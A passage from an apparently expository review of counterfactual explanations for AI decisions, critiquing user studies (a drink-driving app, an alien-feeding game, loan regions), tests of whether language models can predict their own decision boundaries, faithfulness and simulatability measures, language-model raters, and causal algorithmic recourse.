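| Counterfactual | With 3 drinks instead of 4, he would have been under the limit | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | He is over the limit because he had 4 drinks | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | He is over the limit | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Half the cases were over the limit and half under, so giving the same answer every time scores 50%. The counterfactual group did significantly better than the control group, but the gap of 4.6 percentage points is less than two cases out of 40. The causal group did not differ significantly from either of the others. Warren and colleagues also found a significant trend across the three groups in the order the table lists them, though a clear gap between the top and bottom groups could produce this trend by itself.

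The comparison with the causal group matters most here because the causal and counterfactual explanations both point to the same feature, the number of drinks. If the study had compared the counterfactual group with only the control group, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the counterfactual, when some of it may come from drawing attention to one row of the table. This experiment does not show how much each contributes.

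The counterfactual also gives the app's classification of a second person, identical to John except for one drink. By the end of training, the counterfactual group had in effect seen 80 classified cases, compared with 40 for the other groups. Researchers could isolate the value of the counterfactual form by showing another group the same extra cases as ordinary examples.

The experiment counted "don't know" as a wrong answer, so confidence alone could raise a participant's score. A person who feels more confident will press the "don't know" button less and guess more, and half of those guesses will be right. If the control group had pressed it on four more cases out of 40 than the counterfactual group, that alone would account for the gap between them. However, the app marked "don't know" as incorrect during training, which gave participants a reason to stop using it.

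Comparisons with no explanation can be far more lopsided than this. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) built an online game, described in *Let's go to the Alien Zoo*, in which players feed a pack of aliens called shubs. At each of twelve feedings, players choose zero to six leaves from each of five plants. A decision tree, a model made of successive if-then splits, predicts how the pack will grow or shrink on that diet. After every two feedings, all players see a summary of their last two choices. Players in the counterfactual group also see, for each choice, a diet that would have done better.

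In the first experiment, the hidden rule was that the pack grew with the amount of plant 2 (up to five leaves), but only if the diet also had one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. The analysis covered 39 players. Packs in the counterfactual group grew, and the difference between the groups was significant from the ninth feeding onward. After the last feeding, every pack in the control group was at the minimum of two shubs.

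That is a very large effect, but the control group had an almost hopeless task. Only 2 of the 7 possible amounts of plant 4 and 3 of the 7 possible amounts of plant 5 meet the conditions, so about 12% of diets meet both. A player who feeds at random finds one or two such diets in the whole game, while the other group kept receiving better diets. The experiment is good evidence that people can use this information, but people given only a list of successful diets might have done just as well. Kuhl and colleagues recognised that the control group's task was hard and ran a second experiment with a rule that involved only two plants.

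### A shortcut through gender

Warren and colleagues also asked whether people understand categories, such as gender, more easily than numbers, such as weight. In both phases, participants were more accurate on cases about gender than on cases about any other feature. In the testing phase, they also did better on stomach fullness than on weight or drinking duration. Accuracy on gender and stomach fullness rose from training to testing, while accuracy on the three numerical features stayed about the same. The researchers conclude that people understand categorical features more readily, and suggest that software should use them in counterfactuals when there is a choice.

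The way the researchers built the cases suggests another reading. To make a gender case, they took a random person, switched the gender, and kept the case only if the app's verdict changed. The app uses the Widmark equation, which gives a woman a higher blood alcohol level than an otherwise identical man. Every woman whose verdict changed must therefore have been over the limit, and every man whose verdict changed must have been under it. A participant could have got every gender case right by answering "over" for each woman and "under" for each man, without knowing anything about the threshold or the other four features.

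Participants could probably use the same shortcut for stomach fullness, answering "over" for an empty stomach. It doesn't work for weight, because the researchers raised or lowered the weight in steps of 15 kg until the verdict changed, so a 75 kg person could be over or under the limit. The testing phase made the shortcut easier to find, since each question specified which feature to consider.

This would explain why accuracy on these two features improved whichever text people had read. People can notice from feedback on 40 cases that women tend to be over the limit. The result would then reflect the selection of cases more than how people think about categories. Warren and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of values a feature can take. In their materials, gender and stomach fullness had two each, while weight had 36 and length of drinking had 60. They don't claim that a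 category with 20 values would be just as easy.

### Why the nearest counterfactual taught more

The first study with the alien game tested a popular computed score, plausibility. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) expected players to learn more from computationally plausible counterfactuals than from the closest ones. They counted a counterfactual as plausible only if it was an actual example from the training data. They reasoned that repeatedly seeing representative examples would give players a better picture of the data.

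The study recruited 100 people and analysed 74 of them, 40 who saw closest counterfactuals and 34 who saw plausible ones. Both groups started alike, but contrary to expectation, the players who saw closest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs by the last two feedings. The difference was about 0.7 standard deviations at the eleventh feeding and 1.1 at the twelfth.

Pack size is an awkward measure of what a player knows at a given moment. In this version of the game, each diet multiplies the pack by a factor between 0 and 2, so early successes compound. Two players with two shubs each might discover the same diet, with a factor of 1.5. If one starts using it at the eighth feeding and the other at the tenth, they finish with about 15 and 7 shubs, though by then they know the same thing. The larger packs show that players who saw closest counterfactuals reached good diets sooner or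 more often, but not that they ended up with a better grasp of the rule.

The questionnaire gives no sign that they did. After the game, players ticked the plants they thought relevant and, separately, those they thought irrelevant, and each answer received one point for every plant classified correctly. Out of 5 points, the averages were:

| Group | Relevant plants | Irrelevant plants |
|---|---|---|
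| Closest counterfactuals | 2.85 | 3.13 |
| Plausible counterfactuals | 3.21 | 3.18 |

The groups did not differ significantly on either question. Kuhl and colleagues compared the averages with 2.5, the expected score for random ticking, and saw some explicit but imperfect understanding in both groups. However, three of the five plants were relevant, so a player who ticked all five as relevant and none as irrelevant would score 3 on both questions, about the same as either group's average, without having learned which plants to ignore.

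Players may therefore have succeeded mostly by following suggestions. A closest counterfactual might change a single plant by a leaf or two, which is easy to remember until the next feeding, whereas an example from the training data can differ in all five plants. Kuhl and colleagues mention the mental effort of larger differences as one possible cause, and the motivation to do better after a narrow miss as another. They also suggest that people find a counterfactual plausible when it is similar to what really happened. If so, players found the closest ones more plausible, regardless of how the software computed plausibility.

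Whichever cause is right, the result counts against using closeness to the training data as a sign that an explanation will be useful to its readers. In the one direct test here, the counterfactuals that met this criterion worked less well.

### When the answer is on the screen

A single counterfactual does not show which similar profiles the model would also approve. VanNostrand and colleagues tested an alternative that gives a range for each feature and guarantees that the model approves anyone who falls within all the ranges. For the invented bank, such a region might be an income of $50,000 to $60,000, five to ten years in the job, and no more than two cards. The least favourable profile in this region scores exactly 5.0.

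The 252 participants played loan applicants. The model was a random forest with four features: the applicant's income, any co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the loan term. Some participants saw regions and others saw points, presented as a table, as a sentence or on number lines. Participants answered twelve questions, four of each of three kinds. They picked the change most likely to get an application approved, predicted the decision on a new application, and said which feature of an approved application would most likely lead to a rejection if it changed slightly.

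| Measure | Points | Regions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 12 | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Self-reported understanding, out of 25 | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| "Very likely" answers, out of 4 | 1.31 | 2.17 |

The style of presentation had no clear effect on understanding, though people who saw number lines finished the questions about two minutes faster than people who read sentences. The difference between points and regions is very large for this literature. If either degree of "likely" counted as correct in the prediction questions, guessing would give a score of about 4.3, so people shown single points scored barely above chance.

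But participants could see the explanation while they answered. Each question came with a new application and a new explanation for it, and the researchers constructed the answers from the explanations. To predict a decision, participants given a region only had to check whether four numbers fell within four ranges, and about half of them (59 of 127) described doing so. Participants given a point had no ranges to check, and 45 of 125 said they judged by how close the numbers were. Closeness is a poor guide, since the invented bank refuses (49, 5, 2) even though it is very close to counterfactual A.

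The study therefore measured whether the explanation contained the answer and whether people could find it. This is useful because people have to be able to read an explanation before they can learn more from it. But nobody had to apply what they had learned from one application to another, as participants in the drink-driving experiment did, so a high score is not evidence that people understood how the model decides in general. Regions may also have done better because they gave more information, not because of their form. VanNostrand and colleagues cite a study by Bove and colleagues in which several counterfactual points improved understanding compared with one.

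Some answers scored as correct may be wrong about the model. For the questions about small changes, the researchers moved one feature close to the end of its range and treated it as the sensitive one. But the guarantee only covers values within the range, and the model's decision need not change beyond it. For example, an applicant with an income of $58,000, five years in the job and no cards is at the lower limit for years in the job in the region above, so a careful reader would name that feature as the sensitive one. Yet this applicant scores 6.8, and the bank would approve them even on their first day in the job.

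### Prior beliefs and invented worlds

SafeLimit was built on a real equation for blood alcohol, so knowing how drinking affects people is almost the same as knowing how the app works. Participants surely knew beforehand that a fourth drink makes someone more likely to be over the limit. Random assignment should spread such knowledge evenly across the groups, so it can't easily explain the gap between them. But it makes the scores harder to interpret, because a participant who answered 70% of the cases correctly may have learned how to do so from the explanations or from everyday experience. Prior knowledge also leaves participants less to learn, which makes it harder for any explanation to show an effect.

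The loan study had the reverse problem. Its forest had learned some odd patterns, and one explanation in the training materials recommended a lower income and a larger loan. The researchers deliberately mixed intuitive and counterintuitive advice, told participants to ignore their expectations, and offered a bonus for correct answers. This was sensible, since participants who relied on common sense would get questions wrong. But the score then also depends on whether people are willing to set their beliefs aside. In open comments, 69 of the 252 participants expressed confusion about why the model required particular values. One wrote that the reason for the rejection was clear but that "WHY those criteria are valid does not make sense".

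Researchers can also vary how familiar the domain is, as Celar and Byrne did in four experiments reported in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (2023). Participants first saw varied cases, each with the AI system's decision and an explanation, and judged how helpful each explanation was. They then predicted the system's decisions on new cases. The familiar domain was again alcohol limits. Adding a domain that people know little about lets a researcher check whether an explanation still helps when they can't rely on common sense. If people predict well only in the familiar domain, their accuracy probably comes from what they already knew.

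Kuhl and colleagues go furthest in this direction with a game about feeding aliens, and they give a good reason for it. No player has experience with the task, so none arrives with correct beliefs that inflate the score or false ones that get in the way. If one group does better, the cause must be something that happened in the game. Critics call the task unrealistic, but its unfamiliarity is what makes this inference possible.

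The drawback is that the game can't show how people combine an explanation with what they already believe, as loan applicants ordinarily do. This particularly limits the finding about plausible counterfactuals. Kuhl and colleagues point out that every alien diet is equally likely to a newcomer. Players therefore can't recognise a diet drawn from real data as realistic. A loan applicant knows that doubling their income in a month is unrealistic, and might dismiss a close but absurd counterfactual while learning from a more distant, believable one. The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that plausible counterfactuals teach better under all conditions, but it provides little evidence about whether they help loan applicants.

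Counterfactuals do not reliably help people in invented settings. Kuhl and colleagues cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which people performed about equally well with counterfactuals and with plain descriptions, in both an agricultural domain and an abstract one. Kuhl and colleagues think their own game, in which players practised on a pack of aliens, worked because it had a tangible goal and let players act on the feedback at once. That seems plausible, but these features also make the game less like what most people who receive an explanation experience, since a refused applicant gets one letter and no chance to practise.

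### Felt and tested understanding

Self-reports would be an easier substitute for all these tests if people could tell how much they had understood. In the drink-driving experiment, the explanations ranked differently on self-reports and accuracy. The counterfactual group was significantly more satisfied and trusting than the causal group, but no more accurate. It was more accurate than the control group, but not significantly more satisfied. A product team choosing between the counterfactual and causal texts by their ratings would clearly favor the counterfactual ones, even though the accuracy scores show little difference.

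The control group's ratings also cast doubt on the questionnaire, whose first statement is "From the explanation, I understand how the app works." People in the control group had received no explanation, only sentences like "John is over the limit", yet their average satisfaction was 25.9 out of 40, about 3 points higher than the causal group's. The scale is therefore measuring something other than satisfaction with an explanation, perhaps how pleasant or puzzling the session was.

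The alien game produced the reverse pattern. The two kinds of counterfactual led to different pack sizes, but players rated them about equally helpful, at 3.70 and 3.64 on average. Kuhl and colleagues report that Van der Waa and colleagues found no correlation between how understandable people thought the system was and any objective measure of their performance.

VanNostrand and colleagues did find that participants who reported more understanding and gave more confident answers also answered more questions correctly. Together, the two measures accounted for 24% of the variation in scores. The researchers conclude that participants judged their own ability accurately.

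Part of that connection may come from pooling the two kinds of explanation. Regions raised both the test scores and the self-reports, so the people who had them would tend to be high on both measures even if nobody could judge their own understanding. The type of explanation accounted for about 47% of the variation in test scores and 20% of the variation in self-reports. Differences of that size produce a correlation of about

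$$\sqrt{0.47\times 0.20}\approx 0.31$$

by themselves. The full relationship corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49, so there is probably some self-knowledge in it as well, but less than the headline figure suggests. To measure it, the researchers would have to look within each group, at people who saw the same kind of explanation.

The task also made it unusually easy for participants to judge their own understanding. Those with ranges on the screen could see whether a number fell inside them, and those with a single point could tell they were guessing. An applicant who puts away the bank's letter and concludes from counterfactual A that everyone with $50,000 gets a loan has no such signal. She has no reason to feel unsure, and her answers on a questionnaire would look like those of someone who had understood.

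## Counterfactual explanations from language models

A language model can both make a decision and write the explanation for it. Suppose the invented bank replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application as text. The model refuses the same applicant, who earns $45,000, and when a clerk asks what would have changed the decision, it answers that it would have approved her at $50,000. The wording matches counterfactual A, but a search program finds A by running altered inputs until one changes the decision. A language model can write its answer without testing any altered inputs, so the answer is a prediction about its own behaviour. The clerk can check the prediction by submitting the application with the income changed to $50,000 in a new conversation.

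### Asking a model for its own counterfactual

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, ran this check on seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models (32B and 70B), Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. From two to four features, the models predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. Each dataset contained every possible combination of feature values, fewer than 2,000 in all, so the researchers could collect a model's prediction for each one. They therefore knew exactly which altered input was the nearest one that flipped the output. If $x^*$ is that input, the excess distance of a counterfactual $x'$ is

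$$ED = d(x,x') - d(x,x^*),$$

where $d$ is the Gower distance and 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the data.

When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models nearly always wrote one that flipped the output. o3 succeeded every time, but its counterfactuals had an average excess distance of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. Asked how a house could be worth more than $1.5 million, it often gave the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. In the bank example, this would be like telling the applicant that she would get the loan with $200,000, 40 years in her job and no cards, which is true, but she would learn almost nothing about where the threshold lies.

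The researchers then asked for the smallest change that would flip the output and explained how they would measure it. On the income data, the average flip rate fell from 97% to 36%. o3's fell to around 40%, though its successful counterfactuals now overshot by only 0.01 to 0.02. This overshoot average again excludes the failures, and a tiny edit works mainly when the original input was already close to the boundary. Changing too little is worse for the applicant than changing too much, because she would expect an approval she would not get.

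Mayne and colleagues found that unstable predictions were not the main cause of the failures, at least for Llama 3.3 70B on the income data. When they reworded the question in 50 ways, 91% of the counterfactuals that had failed still failed under every wording. Arithmetic was not the cause either, since o3 always picked the nearest of four inputs correctly. They then read 30 reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its answer, from the 70B DeepSeek model. The traces referred to the boundary of some external model, and none included an attempt to predict the model's own output. Instructions to make such predictions barely helped, raising the flip rate on house prices from 21% to 23%.

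*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. Each model was given a target answer and asked to rewrite the input to produce it. The model then answered the rewritten input both in a new conversation and in the same one. The table shows how often the rewritten inputs produced the target answer for two of the models.

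| Task | Llama 3.3 70B, new conversation | Same conversation | Mistral Small 24B, new conversation | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions about people, such as loans | 90% | 77% | 84% | 90% |
| Income over $50,000 | 67% | 99% | 53% | 99% |
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 88% | 71% | 82% | 100% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94% | 86% | 98% | 99% |
| School mathematics | 13% | 61% | 0% | 86% |
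| Whether one sentence follows from another | 87% | 69% | 84% | 98% |

Using a new conversation matters for the mathematics problems because, in the same conversation, a model can still see the target number and repeat it without solving the problem. But the low figures in new conversations are also ambiguous evidence about self-knowledge, because the researchers asked for only the final answer. For example, a Llama model had to rewrite a problem so that its answer became 25. The correct answer to the rewritten problem was 22, and the model answered 26. Weak arithmetic can produce both the faulty rewrite and the wrong answer to it.

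The effect of model size is clearer. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested four Llama 3 and six Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. On film reviews, the average flip rate rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for Qwen. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to succeed more often, but in their results for the simplest prompt, the larger model of a family succeeded more often in 12 of 18 comparisons.

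Kalyvas and colleagues call the flip rate "faithfulness", but that word usually means that an explanation reflects how the model reached its decision, which is a much stronger claim. By their definition, o3's tendency to propose the largest possible house would be perfectly faithful. They also measure the share of edits that fall on words people had marked as evidence for the correct answer. This share was only 50% to 59% even for the largest models. A low share need not be a fault, because an accurate counterfactual for a model that relied on punctuation would change the punctuation and score zero.

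One of the paper's conclusions is that a model's explanations look better but become less faithful when the model must first list the words behind its decision. The reported flip rates only partly support this. Compared with the plain prompt, the listing step lowered flip rates for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks. But it raised them in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and the average across all 20 rose from about 62% to 63%.

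The models in these three studies date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not hold for 2026 models. Larger models may well flip their own outputs more reliably, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its success at flipping its outputs with a small change.

Software can avoid many failed counterfactuals by running the classifier on each candidate. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, present iFlip, in which a language model writes a counterfactual for a separate classifier, receives feedback if the classifier's output doesn't flip, and tries again. Llama 3.3 70B wrote counterfactuals for a news article classifier based on BERT, a much smaller language model. A single attempt flipped the output in 42% of cases, and iFlip with written feedback flipped it in 90%, but iFlip's rewritten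 articles were less similar to the originals. Like the method of Wachter and colleagues, iFlip is a search, so its success doesn't show whether a model can predict its own behaviour.

### Predicting other answers from an explanation

Most explanations from language models give reasons in ordinary prose, but they can still have testable consequences for other inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca and explained that people there rarely eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that it isn't.

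They call the property that this explanation lacked counterfactual simulatability. "Counterfactual" here means any related input, whether or not it flips the output. For each explanation $e$, a language model writes up to ten related questions. People then judge whether the explanation implies an answer to each one, using their own general knowledge to fill gaps. If $C^*$ is the set of questions for which it does, $h_e(x')$ the implied answer and $o_{x'}$ the model's actual answer, then

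$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbf{1}\bigl[h_e(x')=o_{x'}\bigr].$$

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on answering yes-or-no factual questions and on choosing the better of two replies to a post. Precision was about 80%, and it was not much higher when the models wrote their reasoning before the answer than when they explained the answer afterwards.

To check the measure, the researchers took questions a model had answered correctly and made it justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83% to 38%. The measure can therefore detect a very bad explanation, but this result does not show that it can distinguish between two reasonable ones.

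As with other tests of simulatability, the 80% is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the score of a reader who gives the same answer every time. Precision also excludes questions whose answers the explanation doesn't imply, which were more than 40% of those generated in the factual task. Chen and colleagues add a second measure, generality, for how varied the remaining questions are. For example, a bank letter that only repeats one approved profile could have perfect precision but low generality, because it tells the applicant nothing about anyone else.

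The study found no correlation between an explanation's precision and its plausibility, meaning people's judgment that it is factually correct and coherent. The Casablanca explanation, for example, reads well but misleads. The study concludes that training models to win people's approval may not make their explanations more precise. The result also counts against using plausibility ratings in place of a test of precision. It is weaker evidence that precision and plausibility are wholly unrelated, because the annotators agreed only moderately about what the explanations implied, and noisy measurements hide correlations.

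Later work addresses the missing baseline. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had people and language models predict a model's answers with and without the explanation, so the difference measures what the explanation adds. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model predicted another model's answers, given the most influential parts of the input as explanations. Quoting whole sentences helped most among these explanations, while rewriting the top evidence as fluent prose produced very small gains.

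The kind of task also matters. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen et al., 2025) extended the test to news summaries and medical suggestions. Explanations helped people predict the summaries but left much more room for improvement on the medical task. The researchers suggest that the test suits skills better than knowledge. This makes sense because a rule about what to put in a summary applies to the next article, while a fact about one drug may imply little about another.

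*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) states that language models used as readers can bypass explanations. For example, a model asked whether another model will say that penguins can fly doesn't need an explanation, because it can answer the question itself and assume the other model will agree. Comparing predictions made with and without the explanation reveals this problem. But, as with the drink-driving app, even a good explanation can't improve predictions much when the reader already predicts well.

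*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) uses behaviour that is harder to guess. Its software finds surprising responses to real prompts, edits the prompts, and compares 30 responses to the original prompt with 30 to each edited version. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the software renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A reader of the original exchange has to predict whether such an edit changes the behaviour. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if it shifts its frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift is 15 points or less.

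They used this test to evaluate three tools that describe a model's internal activity, with Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B as the models under study and Claude Opus 4.8 as the reader. None of the tools improved the reader's predictions over reading the exchange alone, and replications with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as readers gave the same qualitative result. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever stated that one caused the other. For one tool, a judge found an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The result shows that an explanation can name the right feature without helping even a very capable reader predict the effect of changing it. It does not show that 2026 models explain themselves badly, because these tools' descriptions are not self-explanations.

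### Checking whether the stated reasons mattered

Researchers can also start from an edit that changes a model's output and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova et al., 2023) does this with an editor that inserts text into an input until the prediction changes. Suppose the bank's language model approves an application, but refuses it after someone adds the sentence "She plays the accordion". If the explanation for the refusal mentions only the applicant's two credit cards, it fails the test.

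If the change in output is stable over repeated runs, a failure is good evidence that the explanation left out something that made a difference. The stated reason may still have been true, since the cards may also have counted against her. The failure also concerns only the edited application, so the explanation of the original approval may have been complete. A test that looks for matching words can also fail an explanation unfairly. If the added sentence says that she has just bought a car on credit, the reason "existing debts" covers it, but the words do not match.

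Passing this test shows less than failing it, because an explanation that repeats every fact in the application will mention any insertion and so will always pass. To catch this, a researcher would also have to remove each stated reason and see whether the output changes. Even that can mislead, because several reasons may each be enough to produce the same output. Under the bank's original formula, a man with $20,000, one year in his job and four cards scores 0.2. Removing a card raises his score to only 0.7, so he is still refused, even though the number of cards affects his score. Measuring the change in the probability of approval, as well as whether the decision flips, would reveal such effects.

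Passing all of these tests would show only how the output depends on the input, because two models could respond identically to every edit but reach their answers by different internal processes. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat an explanation as a claim about a model's behaviour, not about its internal computation.

Many researchers plant a hint, such as a suggested answer, in a question and then remove it to see whether the model's answer changes. Some have trained models to acknowledge the hint only when it mattered. But good results with hints may not carry over to other influences. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Hase and Potts in which a method gained 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 on more general questions.

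For their own training, they used varied edits from real conversations, showing a model its earlier response and asking whether a particular edit would have changed it. After training, models predicted the effects of edits better, both in new conversations and for planted hints, which the training had not included. This is encouraging, given how poorly the DeepSeek model predicted its own behaviour in Mayne and colleagues' study. But training models to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour, which are closer to what an applicant would receive, gave weaker and mixed results.

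### Language models as raters

Collecting people's ratings is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to rate explanations instead. To evaluate iFlip, Wang and colleagues had three people and three language models (Gemma 3 27B, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1) rate counterfactuals for ten news articles on six-point scales. They compared iFlip with CGG, which shows the writing model which words matter most, and FIZLE, which only prompts for a minimal edit.

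| Method | Completeness (people / models) | Satisfaction (people / models) | Feasibility (people / models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGG | 2.83 / 3.20 | 2.67 / 3.10 | 2.80 / 3.93 |
| FIZLE | 3.27 / 3.10 | 2.93 / 3.07 | 3.40 / 3.80 |
| iFlip | 5.10 / 4.53 | 5.13 / 4.47 | 4.83 / 4.40 |

The researchers describe the agreement between people and models as relatively strong, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Much of this agreement probably reflects the fact that both groups rated iFlip well above the other methods. FIZLE and CGG scored closer together, and people rated FIZLE higher on all three scales while the models rated CGG higher on all three. These differences are small, and ten articles are too few to rely on them, but researchers would want cheap ratings precisely to measure small differences.

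Feasibility is a particular problem. People agreed well with one another about it (0.87), but the language models did not (0.40). The models' ratings also showed a smaller gap between CGG and iFlip, about half a point compared with two points in people's ratings. It is unclear what either group was rating, since the question asked whether the counterfactual offered practical and realistic actions, and people do not act on a news article to change its topic.

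Before replacing human raters with a language model, researchers would have to decide what the ratings are for. If they want to know which explanations people like, the model should predict how new people would rate new explanations, on each scale separately and for methods of similar quality. The human raters also have to agree with one another. In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. When the task was to choose between replies, kappa was 0.30 between GPT-4 and the annotators and 0.27 among the annotators, where 0 is chance agreement, so matching people was a low standard.

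Chehbouni and colleagues point out that researchers must also ask human annotators and language models the same question. In a well-known benchmark of summaries, annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries. Later papers gave language models different definitions of fluency, scales and comparisons, then treated correlation with the original ratings as support for the models' ratings.

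A model's ratings can also agree with people's because of superficial cues. *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues, examined five public sets of labels used to validate language models as judges. Simple predictors that saw only surface features, such as length, reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels. A model rating counterfactuals could match people by favouring short, fluent ones. To rule this out, a researcher could make two edits to each explanation, one to its wording and one to its meaning. Rewording "$5,000 more income" as "an extra $5,000 a year" should not change the feasibility rating, but replacing it with "three years younger" should lower it.

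That study suggests including an edit that makes a claim more certain. The seven judges it tested were about 12 percentage points better at noticing that a claim covered more cases than at noticing that it had become more certain. In a bank's letter, such an edit could change "the model would have approved you at $50,000" to "you will get the loan if you earn $50,000". A rater that missed the change would give a high score to a promise the bank may not keep.

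People's ratings of explanations are a poor guide to what they have learned, so a language model's agreement with those ratings doesn't show that its scores measure understanding. Researchers would need evidence that the scores predict how well real readers do on new cases, which means testing people at least once for each kind of explanation and reader.

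## From changed features to actions a person can take

The refused applicant might take counterfactual A as advice and try to earn $50,000. Her employer will not raise her pay, so she moves to a job elsewhere that pays $50,000. Her years in the job fall from five to zero, and her new score is 5.0 + 0 − 1.0 = 4.0. The bank refuses her again, by a wider margin than before, when her score was 4.5.

Her score in the new job grows by 0.2 a year, so she needs five years to reach 5.0. If she had ignored the letter and stayed in her old job, she would have reached it in two and a half. To win approval on her first day in a new job, she would have to earn $60,000, which would take a raise three times as large as the one in the letter.

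Counterfactual A is still true, because the bank does approve the profile (50, 5, 2). But the applicant has to choose an action, and the action that raised her income also changed another feature. If her present employer had given her a raise after a year instead, she would have had six years in the job and an income of $48,000 would have been enough, so the letter's target would have been higher than she needed.

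### What the advice takes for granted

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) uses the same two features and two actions to show that a change in a feature does not clearly correspond to an action a person can take. The assumption that it does is the first of four that the paper identifies behind such advice.

Which change is most useful to mention depends partly on how long each one takes. Suppose a lender would accept either $5,000 more income or six more months in the job. If the raise would take six months of hard work, the applicant may as well wait. If she needs the loan now and could increase her income at once, income is the better feature to mention. A letter can also mislead by omission. An applicant told to earn more and owe less has no warning that changing employers will count against her, and may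 not even know that the lender considers length of employment.

The second assumption is that the training data can be used to compare a change in one feature with a change in another. The third is that a lender can give advice without regard to the rest of a person's life. Barocas and colleagues imagine someone who wants to move to a job with better health insurance. That person is unlikely to stay in their current job because a loan letter recommends longer employment. A higher income helps with much more than loans, so an applicant might sensibly prefer it to an easier change that helps only with the loan.

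The fourth assumption is that the model is stable over time, responds to each feature in only one direction, and gives a yes-or-no answer. The invented bank's model meets the second condition, since more income always helps. A more complicated model might favour people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, and an applicant who overshot the target would then be worse off. Real lenders also set an interest rate, so their answer is more than a yes or no. A borrower who would accept only a cheap loan learns little from a counterfactual that leads to an expensive one, and she may not realise that a cheaper loan exists. The lender chooses which rate the letter's counterfactual leads to, and it could choose the most profitable one.

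### Interventions instead of feature changes

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) addresses the first assumption by searching over actions. It uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each feature depends on the others and on unobserved facts about the person. An action is an intervention in this model that sets one or more features to new values, and the equations determine the values of the rest.

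In their example, a bank lends to anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance comes to at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. An ordinary search would tell her to earn $100,000 or to have $30,000 in the bank. But people who want to buy a home save 30% of their salary, so with salary $X_1$ and balance $X_2$,

$$X_2 = 0.3\,X_1 + U_2,$$

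where $U_2$ stands for everything else that affects her balance. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out $U_2$ from what the bank knows about her. It is 25,000 − 22,500 = $2,500.
2. Set her salary to a new value, say $85,000.
3. Use the equation to predict her balance, which becomes 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000.

Her total is then 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, and the bank approves her. She needs a raise of $10,000, where the ordinary counterfactual asked for $25,000. If $x^{\mathrm{F}}$ is her present profile, $h$ is the bank's model and $x^{\mathrm{SCF}}(A)$ is her profile after action $A$ and all its effects, the search is

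$$\arg\min_{A}\ \mathrm{cost}(A;x^{\mathrm{F}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad h\bigl(x^{\mathrm{SCF}}(A)\bigr)\neq h(x^{\mathrm{F}}).$$

Ignoring these effects made the advice in this example too demanding, but it can also make advice fail. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who move a rice paddy uphill because a counterfactual recommends a higher altitude. The temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, so the predicted yield may not improve. They prove that changing just the features named in a counterfactual is guaranteed to produce the profile it describes only if no other feature depends on them. Otherwise the person would have to hold the dependent features constant, for example by keeping her savings from growing when her salary did.

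The causal view also accounts for features that a person can't change directly but that change as a result of her other actions. A credit score, for example, changes when someone pays off a debt. Software commonly sorts features into only two groups, those a person can change and those she can't, and a program that holds the credit score fixed will make wrong predictions.

Taking a new job is harder to represent because it is one action that changes both income and length of employment. Karimi and colleagues mention this case and leave it to later work. A modeller could add a variable for changing employers that affects both features, but she would have to think of it herself because a lender's data may have no column for it.

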